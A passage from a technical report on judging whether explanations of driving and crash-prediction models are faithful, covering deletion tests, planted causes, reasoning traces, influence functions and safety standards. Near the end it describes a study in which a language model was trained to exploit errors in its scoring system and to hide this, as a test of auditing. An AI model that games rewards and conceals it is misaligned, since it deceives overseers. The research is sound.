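|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley: speed, gap, glare | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Other method: speed, glare, gap | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Random (average of six orders) | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Reversed Shapley: glare, gap, speed | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The Shapley order lowers the output fastest. The other method's order beats chance on the first removal but not on the second. One scene is weak evidence, and the comparison favours Shapley because its scores and the test use the same definition of "unknown". A proper test would use hundreds of scenes, and a method would fail if its order did no better than a random one.

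*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) is a good example of the procedure, though its field is not safety-critical. Removing inputs in SHAP's order degraded the forecasts much faster than removing them at random. SHAP draws its background data at random, but the advantage held in each of the five draws tested. SHAP does not always pass. In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025), which tested several methods on a range of datasets, SHAP's average insertion score was worse than that of a random baseline. The test replaced hidden inputs with random numbers from a standard bell curve, whatever the data looked like, and this may be partly responsible for the poor score.

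The main weakness of these tests is that their results depend on how an input is removed. Replacing a closing speed with one from another scene might pair 25 metres per second with a gap of 3 metres, a combination that is very rare in the predictor's training data. A grey patch over a car in a video frame is just as unusual. The output may then fall because the input is unlike the training data, even if the predictor did not use what was removed. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) discusses this problem and cites an experiment in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the replacement value. The invented alarm has the same problem on a small scale, since removing glare lowers the output by 0.12 if glare is treated as unknown and by 0.20 if it is set to zero.

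Testers can at least use more than one replacement, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) does. They can also make the removal realistic. For *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) compared three programs that erase an object from camera images and paint in the background. They chose the one that also removes shadows and reflections. Five annotators rated its edits 4.61 out of 5 on average for realism and quality. The researchers still inspected the edited scenes and discarded those with visible traces, such as the red glow from an erased car's tail light.

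### Randomising the weights, and repeating on near-identical inputs

In the randomisation test, the tester copies the model, replaces the copy's learned weights with random numbers, and runs the explanation method on it with the same input. The copy has learned nothing about crashes, so the explanation should change a great deal. If the heatmap still outlines the same cars, it probably reflects edges in the picture and would look much the same for any network.

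A related check keeps the model the same and changes the output to be explained. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two heatmaps for a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". Both highlight the dog and look essentially the same, so they cannot explain why the network chose one label over the other.

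The randomisation test is easy to pass, and passing it does not show that a method's scores are right. Exact Shapley values, for example, depend only on the model's outputs, so they will change whenever the outputs do. A sound method can also fail the test. When a scene has a single car on an otherwise empty road, even a random network may respond mostly to the car, so busy scenes make a fairer test.

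The stability test reruns the explanation method on inputs that differ by less than the sensors' error. Suppose the closing speed changes from 8.0 to 8.1 metres per second and the model's output moves from 0.72 to 0.73. If the score for glare jumps from 0.11 to 0.25, the developer cannot rely on either score. Methods that use random sampling also need to be rerun on the same input.

Stability can be a misleading sign of faithfulness. An explanation that never changes is perfectly stable but useless. A faithful explanation may have to change suddenly, for example when a decision tree switches to a different branch because the speed crosses a threshold. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) compared heatmap methods for models that label regions of an image. The method with the best deletion results was also the least stable.

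Other tests also give conflicting results. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) includes a comparison of two attribution methods on 1,480 cases. The deletion test detected no difference between them, one method scored better on insertion, and the other scored better on a test like Rudin's, which checks whether the explanation changes with the label. A team that runs every test and reports the best result can make almost any method look good, which is a reason to set the test and the pass mark in advance.

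### Planting a known cause

All of these tests have to infer what the model used. Planting a cause removes much of the guesswork:

1. Build a fault into the training data, for example by adding low sun to most of the crash scenes and few of the safe ones.
2. Train one set of predictors on the altered data and another on clean data.
3. Change only the glare in new scenes, and confirm that the first set responds to it much more than the second.
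4. Run the explanation method on both sets, and count how often it gives glare a high score in each.

The method fails if it misses the fault in the altered predictors or reports one in the clean predictors. The third step is essential because a network may not learn the planted cause, in which case an explanation that leaves it out is correct. The developer's requirement uses the same idea but tests whether an engineer can find the fault with the explanation's help, whereas this test involves only the method.

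Such a test can expose a problem in Shapley values that deletion may miss. Suppose a predictor is built to respond only to glare, and in the reference scenes low sun nearly always comes with a short gap. When glare is unknown, the method has to fill in a value. If it takes values from scenes with a similar gap, the gap will receive a positive score although the predictor never uses it. If it takes them from any scene, the gap correctly scores zero, but the predictor receives combinations of gap and glare that rarely occur. Both versions are called Shapley values, so a team needs to know which one its software uses.

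Passing this test shows only that an explanation method can find faults like the planted one. A heatmap that highlights a bright marker in the corner of a frame may still miss poor picture quality, so a team worried about picture quality should plant blur. Roy and colleagues came close to planting a cause by accident when they edited lighting and weather. But they had no predictor trained on unedited data for comparison, so we can't tell whether their explanations would have listed lighting and weather without the edits.

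### What the accident-anticipation study measured

Karim and colleagues' study shows how easily a test of plausibility can be mistaken for a test of faithfulness. To compare the heatmaps with human gaze, the study had 12 volunteers watch 100 dashcam clips, half with crashes, while an eye tracker recorded about 720,000 gaze points. The main measure rescales each heatmap to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the places where people looked. A score of 1 means that the values there are, on average, one standard deviation above the average for the whole frame.

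On the crash clips, Grad-CAM and its variant XGrad-CAM both scored 1.23, Grad-CAM++ scored 1.13, and Eigen-CAM scored only 0.10. Karim and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM explains the network well and that Eigen-CAM, which produces scattered maps, does not.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the scores only measure how closely each heatmap resembles human attention. If the network had relied on picture quality, a map that highlighted the cars would have scored well even though it was wrong, and a faithful map would have been scattered across the frame and scored badly. The ranking is uncertain even as a measure of plausibility, because Grad-CAM++ scored higher than Grad-CAM, 0.76 to 0.70, on another measure of agreement with the gaze data.

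Karim and colleagues describe the highlighted pixels as causally affecting the decision, but their study includes no faithfulness test. Running one would have taken little effort. They could have blurred the hottest cells of each heatmap and compared the fall in crash probability with the fall from blurring the same number of random cells.

### Written traces in driving models

Traces are highly plausible because they read like a driver's own account. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested whether they are also faithful, and most found poor faithfulness.

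Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained versions of a driving model on different combinations of inputs. The version that wrote out its reasoning scored 92.56 for planning three seconds ahead, and one that didn't scored 92.58. A version with neither reasoning nor camera images scored 92.92. When they instead removed the text describing the route and the vehicle's own motion, the score fell to 54.56. The models had apparently learned to extend the vehicle's current motion, which usually works. Song and colleagues also replaced the decision in the written reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, and the score hardly changed, at 92.39.

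Two different paths can both score well, so a steady score does not quite prove that the text has no influence. Manalu and colleagues therefore edited the reasoning text of four driving models and measured how far each new path moved from the one produced with the model's own text. To rule out a reaction to wording alone, they subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase. For scale, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the average movement along the path in metres, with AutoVLA's figures from the first of its two datasets.

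| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.45 | 0.20 | 2.37 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION respond more to missing text than to a change in its meaning. Alpamayo-1.5 does respond to meaning, but this response is at most 19% as large as its response to blank cameras. Manalu and colleagues call the link weak, partly because they compare it with the effect of losing the cameras, and few changes could matter more to a driving model. Rewriting the decision still moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by 2.1 metres, which is enough to matter on a road.

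Another check compared the unedited text with the path. When AutoVLA's text mentioned going left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. For Alpamayo-1.5, the figure was 71 of 155, about what would be expected by chance. Some of those mismatches may not be errors, because a car can move slightly left within its lane on a road that bends right. AutoVLA's text describes the path well but has little influence on it, whereas Alpamayo-1.5's text has more influence but describes the direction badly. A team that ran only one of these checks would misjudge either model.

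The traces did better when Manalu and colleagues erased the object the text had given as a reason. In every scene they examined, the new text stopped mentioning that object, but the path did not always follow the new text. The traces therefore responded to what was in the images, which is useful, but did not reliably explain what the vehicle would do.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about Alpamayo-R1. Both work at Nvidia, which developed the model. They ran it on 1,996 driving scenes, first with clean images and then with noise, fog, darkness or extra brightness. The path deviated by 4.1 metres on average when the explanation stayed identical, and by 21.8 metres when any word changed. These figures combine the differences at all 64 points of the path (the square root of the sum of their squares), so they are not distances on the road. If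 the difference were the same at every point, 4.1 would mean about 0.5 metres at each point and 21.8 about 2.7 metres.

One condition simulates sun glare by making the whole image 1.6 times brighter. This is a crude approximation, because a low sun washes out only one part of the view. The explanation changed in 32% of scenes. Using a changed explanation as an alarm detected 73% of the large deviations and gave false alarms in 10% of the remaining scenes. Under the heaviest noise, it detected 63% and gave false alarms in 27%. The text alone gave no sign of a problem, because the model wrote that the lane ahead was clear just as confidently with corrupted images as with clean ones.

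Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that the link is a correlation. Bad images may change the text and the path separately, and Manalu and colleagues' results for the same model suggest that this explains at least part of the correlation. Two of their three changes to the meaning of Alpamayo-R1's text had less than 3.2% of the effect on its path that blank cameras had. A changed explanation may therefore be a useful warning that something is wrong without being a faithful account of why. A vehicle couldn't yet use this warning, because it requires a clean copy of the same images for comparison, and the model took 8 to 15 seconds per scene.

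Priyadershi and Frtunikj also found that Alpamayo-R1's path errors were 11.8% smaller when it wrote an explanation than when they cut the explanation off after one token (a word or part of a word). Song and colleagues found no such benefit in their models. Writing an explanation may help Alpamayo-R1 because of its content, or because generating it gives the model more computation. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

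*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) is a different kind of benchmark that tests whether driving models can identify causes in a scene at all. It uses causal graphs of real scenes to label what was affecting the vehicle, what could soon affect it, and what was merely visible. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, against 45.8% for guessing, and four did worse than guessing. Accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to the accuracy of the models' paths. These results are evidence about what the models understand, not about whether their explanations are faithful, because a model with a poor grasp of causes could still report its own poor reasons accurately. The benchmark plants no cause in any model, so it cannot replace the planted-cause test.

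Swapping Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning in a single scene did not change its path. Manalu and colleagues found a clear effect for the same model across 349 driving events, and their result deserves more weight because the sample is larger.

Training might strengthen the link between a model's reasoning and its path. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes rewarding a model when its own reasoning makes its path more probable than reasoning for a different manoeuvre would. But the reasoning and the path can agree and both be wrong about the road. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) found that counterfactual reasoning mainly changed which actions driving models chose, without basing the reasoning more firmly on the images. A team that trains with a reward for agreement also needs a different test of faithfulness, because training has already optimised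 the model for agreement.

### Using an interpretable model instead

Rudin argues that developers should avoid this problem in high-stakes decisions by using interpretable models, whose form is restricted so that people can follow how they reach an output. Examples are a short list of rules or a sum of a few weighted inputs. The explanation is then the model itself, so it is faithful by construction.

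Rudin argues against explaining complex models. If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user cannot tell which ones. Even an explanation that matches every output can misrepresent the model, because it might use different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending for US courts. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and concluded that the program depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

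The dilemma is strongest against explanations that are simplified copies of the model. The Oxford texts, which describe one tree out of a forest, are open to a similar objection. The dilemma has less force against a counterfactual, which makes one claim that anybody can check by running the model. A counterfactual is incomplete, but that doesn't make it wrong. Rudin separately objects that incomplete explanations can leave out so much that they no longer help anyone find a fault, and the developer then has two things to debug instead of one.

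Rudin also denies that interpretable models must be less accurate. She says the difference in accuracy is often insignificant when the data consist of meaningful quantities. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and being able to understand the results led to larger gains because it exposed errors in the data. She reports that a three-rule model using only age and past crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 entries.

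McDermid and colleagues reply that interpretable models are less powerful than many others and might not perform well enough at the task. In a vehicle, performance affects safety. If an interpretable model misses crashes that a neural network would have predicted, people are hurt, even if the misses can be clearly explained. The disagreement is therefore largely about the size of the accuracy gap, which a team can measure for its own application.

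In *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026) predict which road users around a vehicle are critical, meaning that failing to detect them could lead to a dangerous situation. They ruled out more complex models because they considered reduced traceability inappropriate for safety, and compared simpler ones on about 5.5 million labelled objects from simulated traffic. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of critical objects found with the share of alerts that were correct. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, scored 0.68. A random forest scored 0.94 in the detailed results, although the paper's summary gives 0.96.

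Logistic regression was the more readable model, but it missed 27% of the critical objects, a serious drawback when the forest missed 6%. The forest is also described as simple, but its traceability is doubtful because the Oxford texts could explain only one tree.

The exact figures need some caution. Gamerdinger and colleagues chose each model's alert threshold by its score on the test data, which inflates the results. They computed their labels from formulas about speed, distance and where each road user could move, so the scores measure how well the models reproduce those formulas. They tested no neural network, so the study can't show how much accuracy they gave up by ruling one out.

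Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for the invented predictor, which has three meaningful inputs. Its developers should fit the simplest model they can and count the crashes it misses. If it misses no more than the existing predictor, there is little reason to keep the existing one. A predictor that works from dashcam video takes pixels as input, and Rudin agrees that neural networks have a large advantage on such data and that interpretability is much harder to define for it. She believes developers can still build in some interpretability without losing accuracy. Concept layers such as CW-Net, which tie a planner's decisions to ideas that people can name, are one attempt. Such a layer is faithful only if its concepts drive the output, which developers can test by changing a concept's value and checking whether the planned path changes.

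## Developers: using explanations to find and repair faults

A good explanation helps developers find a real fault sooner, or more often, than they would without it. Developers who have no explanation can still read the code, sort the errors by weather, or retrain on different data. A fair test therefore gives two groups of developers the same faulty model, data and amount of time, but gives only one group the explanation.

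A developer can name the right cause and still make a bad repair. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) therefore treats debugging as a decision and scores it by the repaired model's performance on new data. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned benchmark that applies the same principle to agents that learn from rewards. An AI coding agent will repair deliberately broken agents, with various explanation methods and with no explanation. The benchmark has no results yet.

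### The debugging procedure

Suppose the invented vehicle's test fleet has logged 300 false alarms. The developer then works through six steps:

1. Gather failures. One alarm may have a freak cause, so the developer takes all 300, plus 300 scenes in which the predictor correctly stayed silent.
2. Explain them. Glare has the largest Shapley value in 180 of the false alarms, but in only 30 of the silent scenes.
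3. Form a hypothesis that could turn out to be wrong, such as "low sun sets off alarms even when everyone on the road is plainly visible".
4. Change the suspected cause and rerun. With glare set to zero and nothing else altered, 150 of the 180 alarms stop. The other 30 need a different explanation.
5. Repair the data or the model.
6. Test on fresh scenes that played no part in the earlier steps. These must include real crashes in low sun, in case the repair has made the predictor miss them.

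Explanations can also help with the first step. *Can Attribution Predict Planning Errors?* (2026) found that certain patterns in attribution maps correlate with larger path errors in three driving planners and predict collision risk. The method is too slow to run in a moving vehicle, but a developer could use it to choose which logged scenes to review.

Skipping the fourth step is a mistake even when a heatmap already seems to show the cause. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) show why in *Feature salience*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs after adding a translucent watermark to 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. These networks learned to use the watermark, and their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on pictures where the watermark was equally common for both animals. They trained other networks on pictures where the watermark carried no information or was absent.

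All five heatmap methods highlighted the watermark for all of these networks, even those trained without watermarked pictures. Whether a picture had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance assigned to that area, while what the network had learned explained at most 3%. Clark and colleagues ignored the sign of the scores, so maps that separate evidence for "dog" from evidence against it might do better. Still, the sun is as eye-catching as a watermark, so a heatmap that highlights the sun is poor evidence that a predictor uses it.

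### Is glare a hazard or an accident of the data?

Rerunning the predictor shows how much it responds to glare, but not whether it should. For that, the developer needs data from outside the training set. Suppose low sun appears in 60% of the training set's crash clips and 15% of its safe clips. The odds of low sun are 60/40 = 1.5 among the crashes and 15/85 ≈ 0.18 among the safe clips, which is a ratio of 8.5. If the clips were a fair sample of driving, low sun would multiply the crash rate by about 8.5. The fleet's full records give a very different figure:

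| | Hours driven | Crashes | Crashes per 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 80,000 | 24 | 3.0 |
| No low sun | 320,000 | 64 | 2.0 |

Here the ratio is 1.5, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 to 2.4. The fleet has had too few crashes to show whether glare is a hazard at all, but enough to show that the training set greatly exaggerates it. Low sun also tends to coincide with rush hour, so the developer should compare hours with similar traffic before attributing even the 1.5 to glare.

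Developers can also check how glare could cause a crash. If glare hides pedestrians, the extra crashes should occur mainly where the bright patch covers the person the vehicle hit. Crashes should be no more common than usual when the sun is low but off to one side. The predictor can't distinguish these cases because it receives only the strength of the glare, not its position. If the hazard is real, the best repair may be to add an input for whether glare covers part of the road, rather than to lower the weight on glare.

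Glare could also be useful to the predictor without being a hazard. Clark and colleagues point out that a good model may need an input with no link to the outcome, because it helps to correct another input. If glare makes the camera underestimate the gap, the predictor needs the glare input to correct the estimate. A developer who deleted that input would then make the predictions worse.

If the link is a coincidence in the data, the developer can add safe clips with low sun and retrain. The repaired predictor may then score lower on the old test set, which contains the same coincidence, and a developer who judged the repair by that set would undo it. In the watermark experiment, networks trained on balanced pictures had an AUC of 0.89 on biased test pictures, compared with 0.92 for networks that used the shortcut. On balanced test pictures, the networks that used the shortcut fell to 0.79,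 while those trained on balanced pictures still scored 0.89.

### Tracing an output to its training examples

Before changing the training data, it helps to know which clips taught the predictor to react to glare. The direct method is to remove one clip, retrain, and see how the output changes, but this takes a full training run for every clip. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics that estimates the result without retraining:

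I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example, t is the scene in question, and L is the loss, the error that training tries to minimise. ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the model's parameters, and it describes how training on z would change them. The Hessian, H, is the curvature of the average training loss, and it describes how quickly that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. ∇L(t) converts a change in the parameters into a change in the error on t. With n training examples, removing z changes the error on t by about −I(z, t)/n. To trace an output instead of an error, the developer replaces ∇L(t) with the gradient of the output.

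A toy model shows that influence estimates can be accurate for removing one clip but badly wrong for removing several. Its only parameter is its output for every low-sun scene, and it is trained on five clips, four labelled 1 for a crash and one labelled 0. Minimising half the squared error gives an output of 4/5 = 0.8. For one crash clip, H is 1 and ∇L(z) is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so the influence on the output is 0.2. Removing the clip should therefore lower the output by 0.2/5 = 0.04, to 0.76, which is close to the 3/4 = 0.75 that retraining gives. If the developer removes all four crash clips, the four estimates add up to a fall of 0.16, to 0.64, but retraining on the remaining clip gives 0. A fault like the one with glare probably comes from thousands of clips acting together, and adding up single influences is least reliable for such large groups.

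The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions. Even with several minima, the formula can still predict how a strict local minimum will move, as *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) explains. But retraining on slightly different data may lead to a different minimum, and *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) points out that local gradients cannot predict such a jump. *MAGIC* (2025) finds that the usual approximations can correlate poorly with the real effect, and offers an exact computation instead.

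In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions find the right training examples. They trained language models with and without the sentences that contain a particular grammatical pattern, and kept the test questions that only the model with those sentences got right. They then counted how many of the ten most influential sentences contained the pattern. For their largest model, the share reached 86% for one pattern but only 30% for another, and for facts it was 35% at most. Many of the other influential sentences were indirectly relevant.

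A keyword search did worse than influence functions in most cases, but it scored 100% on the pattern where they scored 30%. The developer should therefore start by searching the clips for low sun, which takes little effort.

The standard influence formula can fail entirely for models that control machines. In *IF-CPS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) planted faulty demonstrations among the 100 used to train a controller, then measured how well influence scores separated them from the sound ones. For a building's heating and cooling, with 10% of the demonstrations faulty, the standard formula had an AUC of 0.50, no better than guessing. Their own version, which also traces breaches of safety limits and follows errors through the physical system, reached 0.92. It beat the standard formula in 18 of 24 settings. However, each result averages only three training runs, and the new version had no advantage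 on a simulated moon landing (0.67 against 0.68).

### Sufficient and necessary causes of a crash

Developers can use influence functions to look for a failure's causes in the training data, but they may also want to know what in the scene caused it. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, study simulated cars, each steered by a neural network, that crash on tracks with 15 to 19 obstacles. Their method only removes obstacles and reruns the simulation, without examining the inside of the network.

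They define two kinds of explanation:

- A sufficient explanation is a set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when all the others are gone. The test starts from an empty track and puts the set back.
- A necessary explanation is a set of obstacles whose removal changes the outcome. The test starts from the full track and takes the set away.

Both sets must be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of either set would pass the same test. One crash can have several explanations of each kind.

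In their example, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, so they form a sufficient explanation. A developer who removed only obstacle 3 would still see the crash, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough to reproduce it. Removing obstacles 1 and 3 together changes the outcome, so they form a necessary explanation, although they could not cause the crash by themselves.

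The developer needs a necessary explanation to know what to change to avoid the failure, because changing part of one sufficient set may leave another that still causes it. A sufficient explanation is more useful for producing test cases, since the developer can keep obstacles 3, 5 and 6, vary everything else, and get many versions of a rare crash. Yaacov and colleagues build on *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026), which covered only sufficient explanations.

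By the same definitions, glare alone is a necessary explanation for each of the 150 false alarms that stopped when the developer set glare to zero, but not for the 0.72 alarm, which sounds even without glare.

Trying every set of obstacles takes too long, so Yaacov and colleagues use a shortcut:

1. Simulate the crash and list the obstacles that the car observed and that somebody could move.
2. Remove 50 random sets of these obstacles, one set at a time, and keep the sets whose removal changes the outcome.
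3. Discard any set that contains a smaller successful one.
4. Give each obstacle a responsibility score of 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest remaining set that includes it. An obstacle in no set scores 0.
5. Remove obstacles from the full scene in order of their scores until the outcome changes.
6. Search among the removed obstacles for a minimal set that is enough to change it.

Poor scores slow the search but do not make its answer wrong, provided that removing every removable obstacle would prevent the crash. In the experiments, the obstacle that the car hit could not be removed, so the guarantee holds only if the car could have avoided that obstacle on an otherwise empty track.

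The experiments used a simple simulator, LiteRacer, with 12 kinds of track, and a more realistic one, MetaDrive, with three. Each kind of track had 100 crashes. Yaacov and colleagues first compared their search with an exhaustive one that tries small sets before large ones. They then used necessary explanations to generate counterfactuals, by moving only the obstacles in the explanation until the car avoided the original crash. They compared this method with random changes and with DeCaF, an earlier method that learns from past passes and failures which changes to try. The table averages the results over all tracks and numbers of obstacles. Distance measures how far the new scene is from the original, so lower is better.

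| | LiteRacer | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation runs, exhaustive search | 619 | 795 |
| Simulation runs, guided search | 367 | 647 |
| Distance, necessary explanations | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Distance, DeCaF | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Distance, random changes | 0.66 | 0.34 |

With 400 simulation runs per crash, necessary explanations and random changes both produced a working counterfactual every time in LiteRacer, while DeCaF sometimes failed. In MetaDrive, no method always succeeded, but necessary explanations had the highest success rate in every setting. Necessary explanations took about as long as random changes, and DeCaF was generally slower.

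The saving over exhaustive search was 41% in LiteRacer but only 19% in MetaDrive, the more realistic simulator. The definition of a changed outcome is also broad, since hitting a different obstacle counts. Developers cannot remove parked cars from the road, so even with a necessary explanation they still have to find out why the network handles obstacles 1 and 3 together badly before they can repair it. Yaacov and colleagues measured computing effort and the quality of counterfactuals, not whether developers found faults sooner.

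### Planting faults for people to find

Experiments with people come closer to testing whether explanations help developers find and repair faults. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. Some of the classifiers had a planted fault, such as wrong labels in the training data or a reliance on the image background. The testers saw pictures, the model's predictions and one of three kinds of heatmap, then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

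The testers rejected the model with wrong labels, giving it median ratings of 1 or 2, but mostly because its predictions were visibly wrong. For the model that relied on the background, the medians were 2, 2 and 3, depending on the heatmap, and some testers still recommended it. Most said that the heatmap had not highlighted what they expected, so they had noticed a sign of the fault but weren't sure what to conclude from it. Every tester saw heatmaps, so the study can't show how people would have done without them.

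Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added that comparison in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They also separated people who suspected a fault from people who did not, by telling only one group in advance which misleading signals a model might rely on. About half of the 200 participants had trained a model before. Participants saw heatmaps, scores for named concepts, the most influential training examples, or only the model's predictions. The table gives their median ratings on the same scale.

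| Explanation | Not warned, sound model | Not warned, faulty model | Warned, sound model | Warned, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the faulty model. The explanations lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, but a 3 is neutral, and people who saw influential examples also gave the sound model a 3. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model, and concept scores require someone to name the suspicious concept beforehand.

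The same study's tests without participants explain part of this. Heatmaps generally highlighted a visible tag in a picture when the model relied on it. They also tended to highlight the tag when the model did not rely on it, much as Clark and colleagues later found with watermarks. No heatmap method reliably revealed that a model relied on background blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

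Some explanations have helped much more. Rachum and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Olson and colleagues with an agent that played Space Invaders but could not see its own ship. The share of non-experts who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90% after they saw altered game scenes that would have changed the agent's action.

A more recent experiment gave researchers far more freedom to investigate. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how the company taught a language model a list of 52 invented errors in the system that scored its answers, such as a preference for chocolate in any recipe. The company then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors and to hide this. The model also exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit. Four teams investigated, knowing only that something was wrong, and later received one of the odd behaviours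 as a clue. Three teams found the cause, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the training data.

The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It found the training documents about the scoring errors with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that picks out features inside a network that people may be able to interpret. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search by meaning, using the same query, found them just as well. The autoencoder did better when the starting point was a single odd output. For an omelette recipe that included chocolate, the search returned only more recipes, while the autoencoder still pointed to the scoring errors. Four teams are too few to compare methods, and Anthropic warns that real faults may not trace back to a small, clearly defined set of documents.

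Experiments like this are hard to repeat because participants cannot take part again once they know the answer (*AuditBench*, 2026). Researchers have therefore begun to use AI investigators. According to Rachum and colleagues, *AuditBench* found that tools that score well when tested alone often fail to help an AI investigator. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that the results can depend on how researchers planted the fault, and that it is unclear whether they apply to faults that arise naturally.

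When developers don't suspect a particular fault, a program can at least list possible ones. *UNMASK* (2026) shows training examples, without their labels, to a language model and asks for patterns that recur but should not matter to the task. Each suggestion comes with a true-or-false test that a computer can run on any example. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) looks for patterns in the explanations instead. It planted five misleading sounds in training data, and the models came to rely on four of them. The program clearly identified three of the four and raised no false alarms. The fourth was wind, which the program described only as "a continuous sound", but that would still give a developer something to change and rerun.

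## Safety assessors: which kinds of explanation can count as evidence

A developer can use an unreliable hint because they can test it by changing something and rerunning the model. A safety assessor has to base an approval on evidence that other people can examine later. An explanation therefore has to be both faithful to the model and the right kind of evidence for the assessor's question. For example, a perfectly faithful list of the inputs that matter most to the crash predictor would not show how low sun could lead to a collision.

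### Seven stages of assessment

*Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into seven stages, put together from existing safety standards and guidance. The last column gives examples for the invented predictor.

| Stage | What the assessor has to establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Which conditions can lead to dangerous behaviour, and by what steps | How low sun could end in needless hard braking |
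| Safety requirements | That the demands on the model follow from what would make the vehicle safe | How many crashes the predictor may miss, and how many false alarms it may raise |
| Data management | That the data cover the conditions of use | Whether the training set has enough safe scenes with low sun |
| Model development | That the training process suits the requirements | Why the team chose this model and these three inputs |
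| Verification | That the finished model meets each requirement | Results on scenes that the developers never used |
| Runtime monitoring | That the vehicle can detect trouble as it drives | A warning when glare is stronger than in any training scene |
| Incident investigation | What failed, and whether it was the root cause or a symptom | Why an alarm came too late |

### What the standards and AMLAS ask for

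Three ISO documents cover this work for road vehicles, and *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes how they divide it. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken camera or a programming error. ISO 21448 deals with functional insufficiencies, where everything works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation, such as when a working camera cannot see into a low sun. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both to learned models.

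ISO/PAS 8800 leaves vehicle-level hazard and risk analysis to other standards. As *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) points out, it assumes that engineers have analysed safety and written requirements for the system before its own process begins. They then derive requirements for the model. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the recommended starting points include the range of inputs the model will receive, the safety analyses, and weaknesses found in operation. Later clauses cover data, testing and monitoring on the road.

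ISO/PAS 8800 focuses on principles for building a safety argument for each project because, according to its introduction, uses of AI are too varied and change too quickly for detailed requirements. It was already due for revision by February 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's catalogue.

The most important part of ISO/PAS 8800 for explanations is its model of how an AI system fails. A triggering condition activates a fault or an insufficiency, which causes an error in the AI component that then spreads through the system. In the invented vehicle, the triggering condition is low sun, the insufficiency is that the predictor learned to give glare too much weight, and the error is a false alarm. The planner then brakes hard, and the car behind may hit the vehicle.

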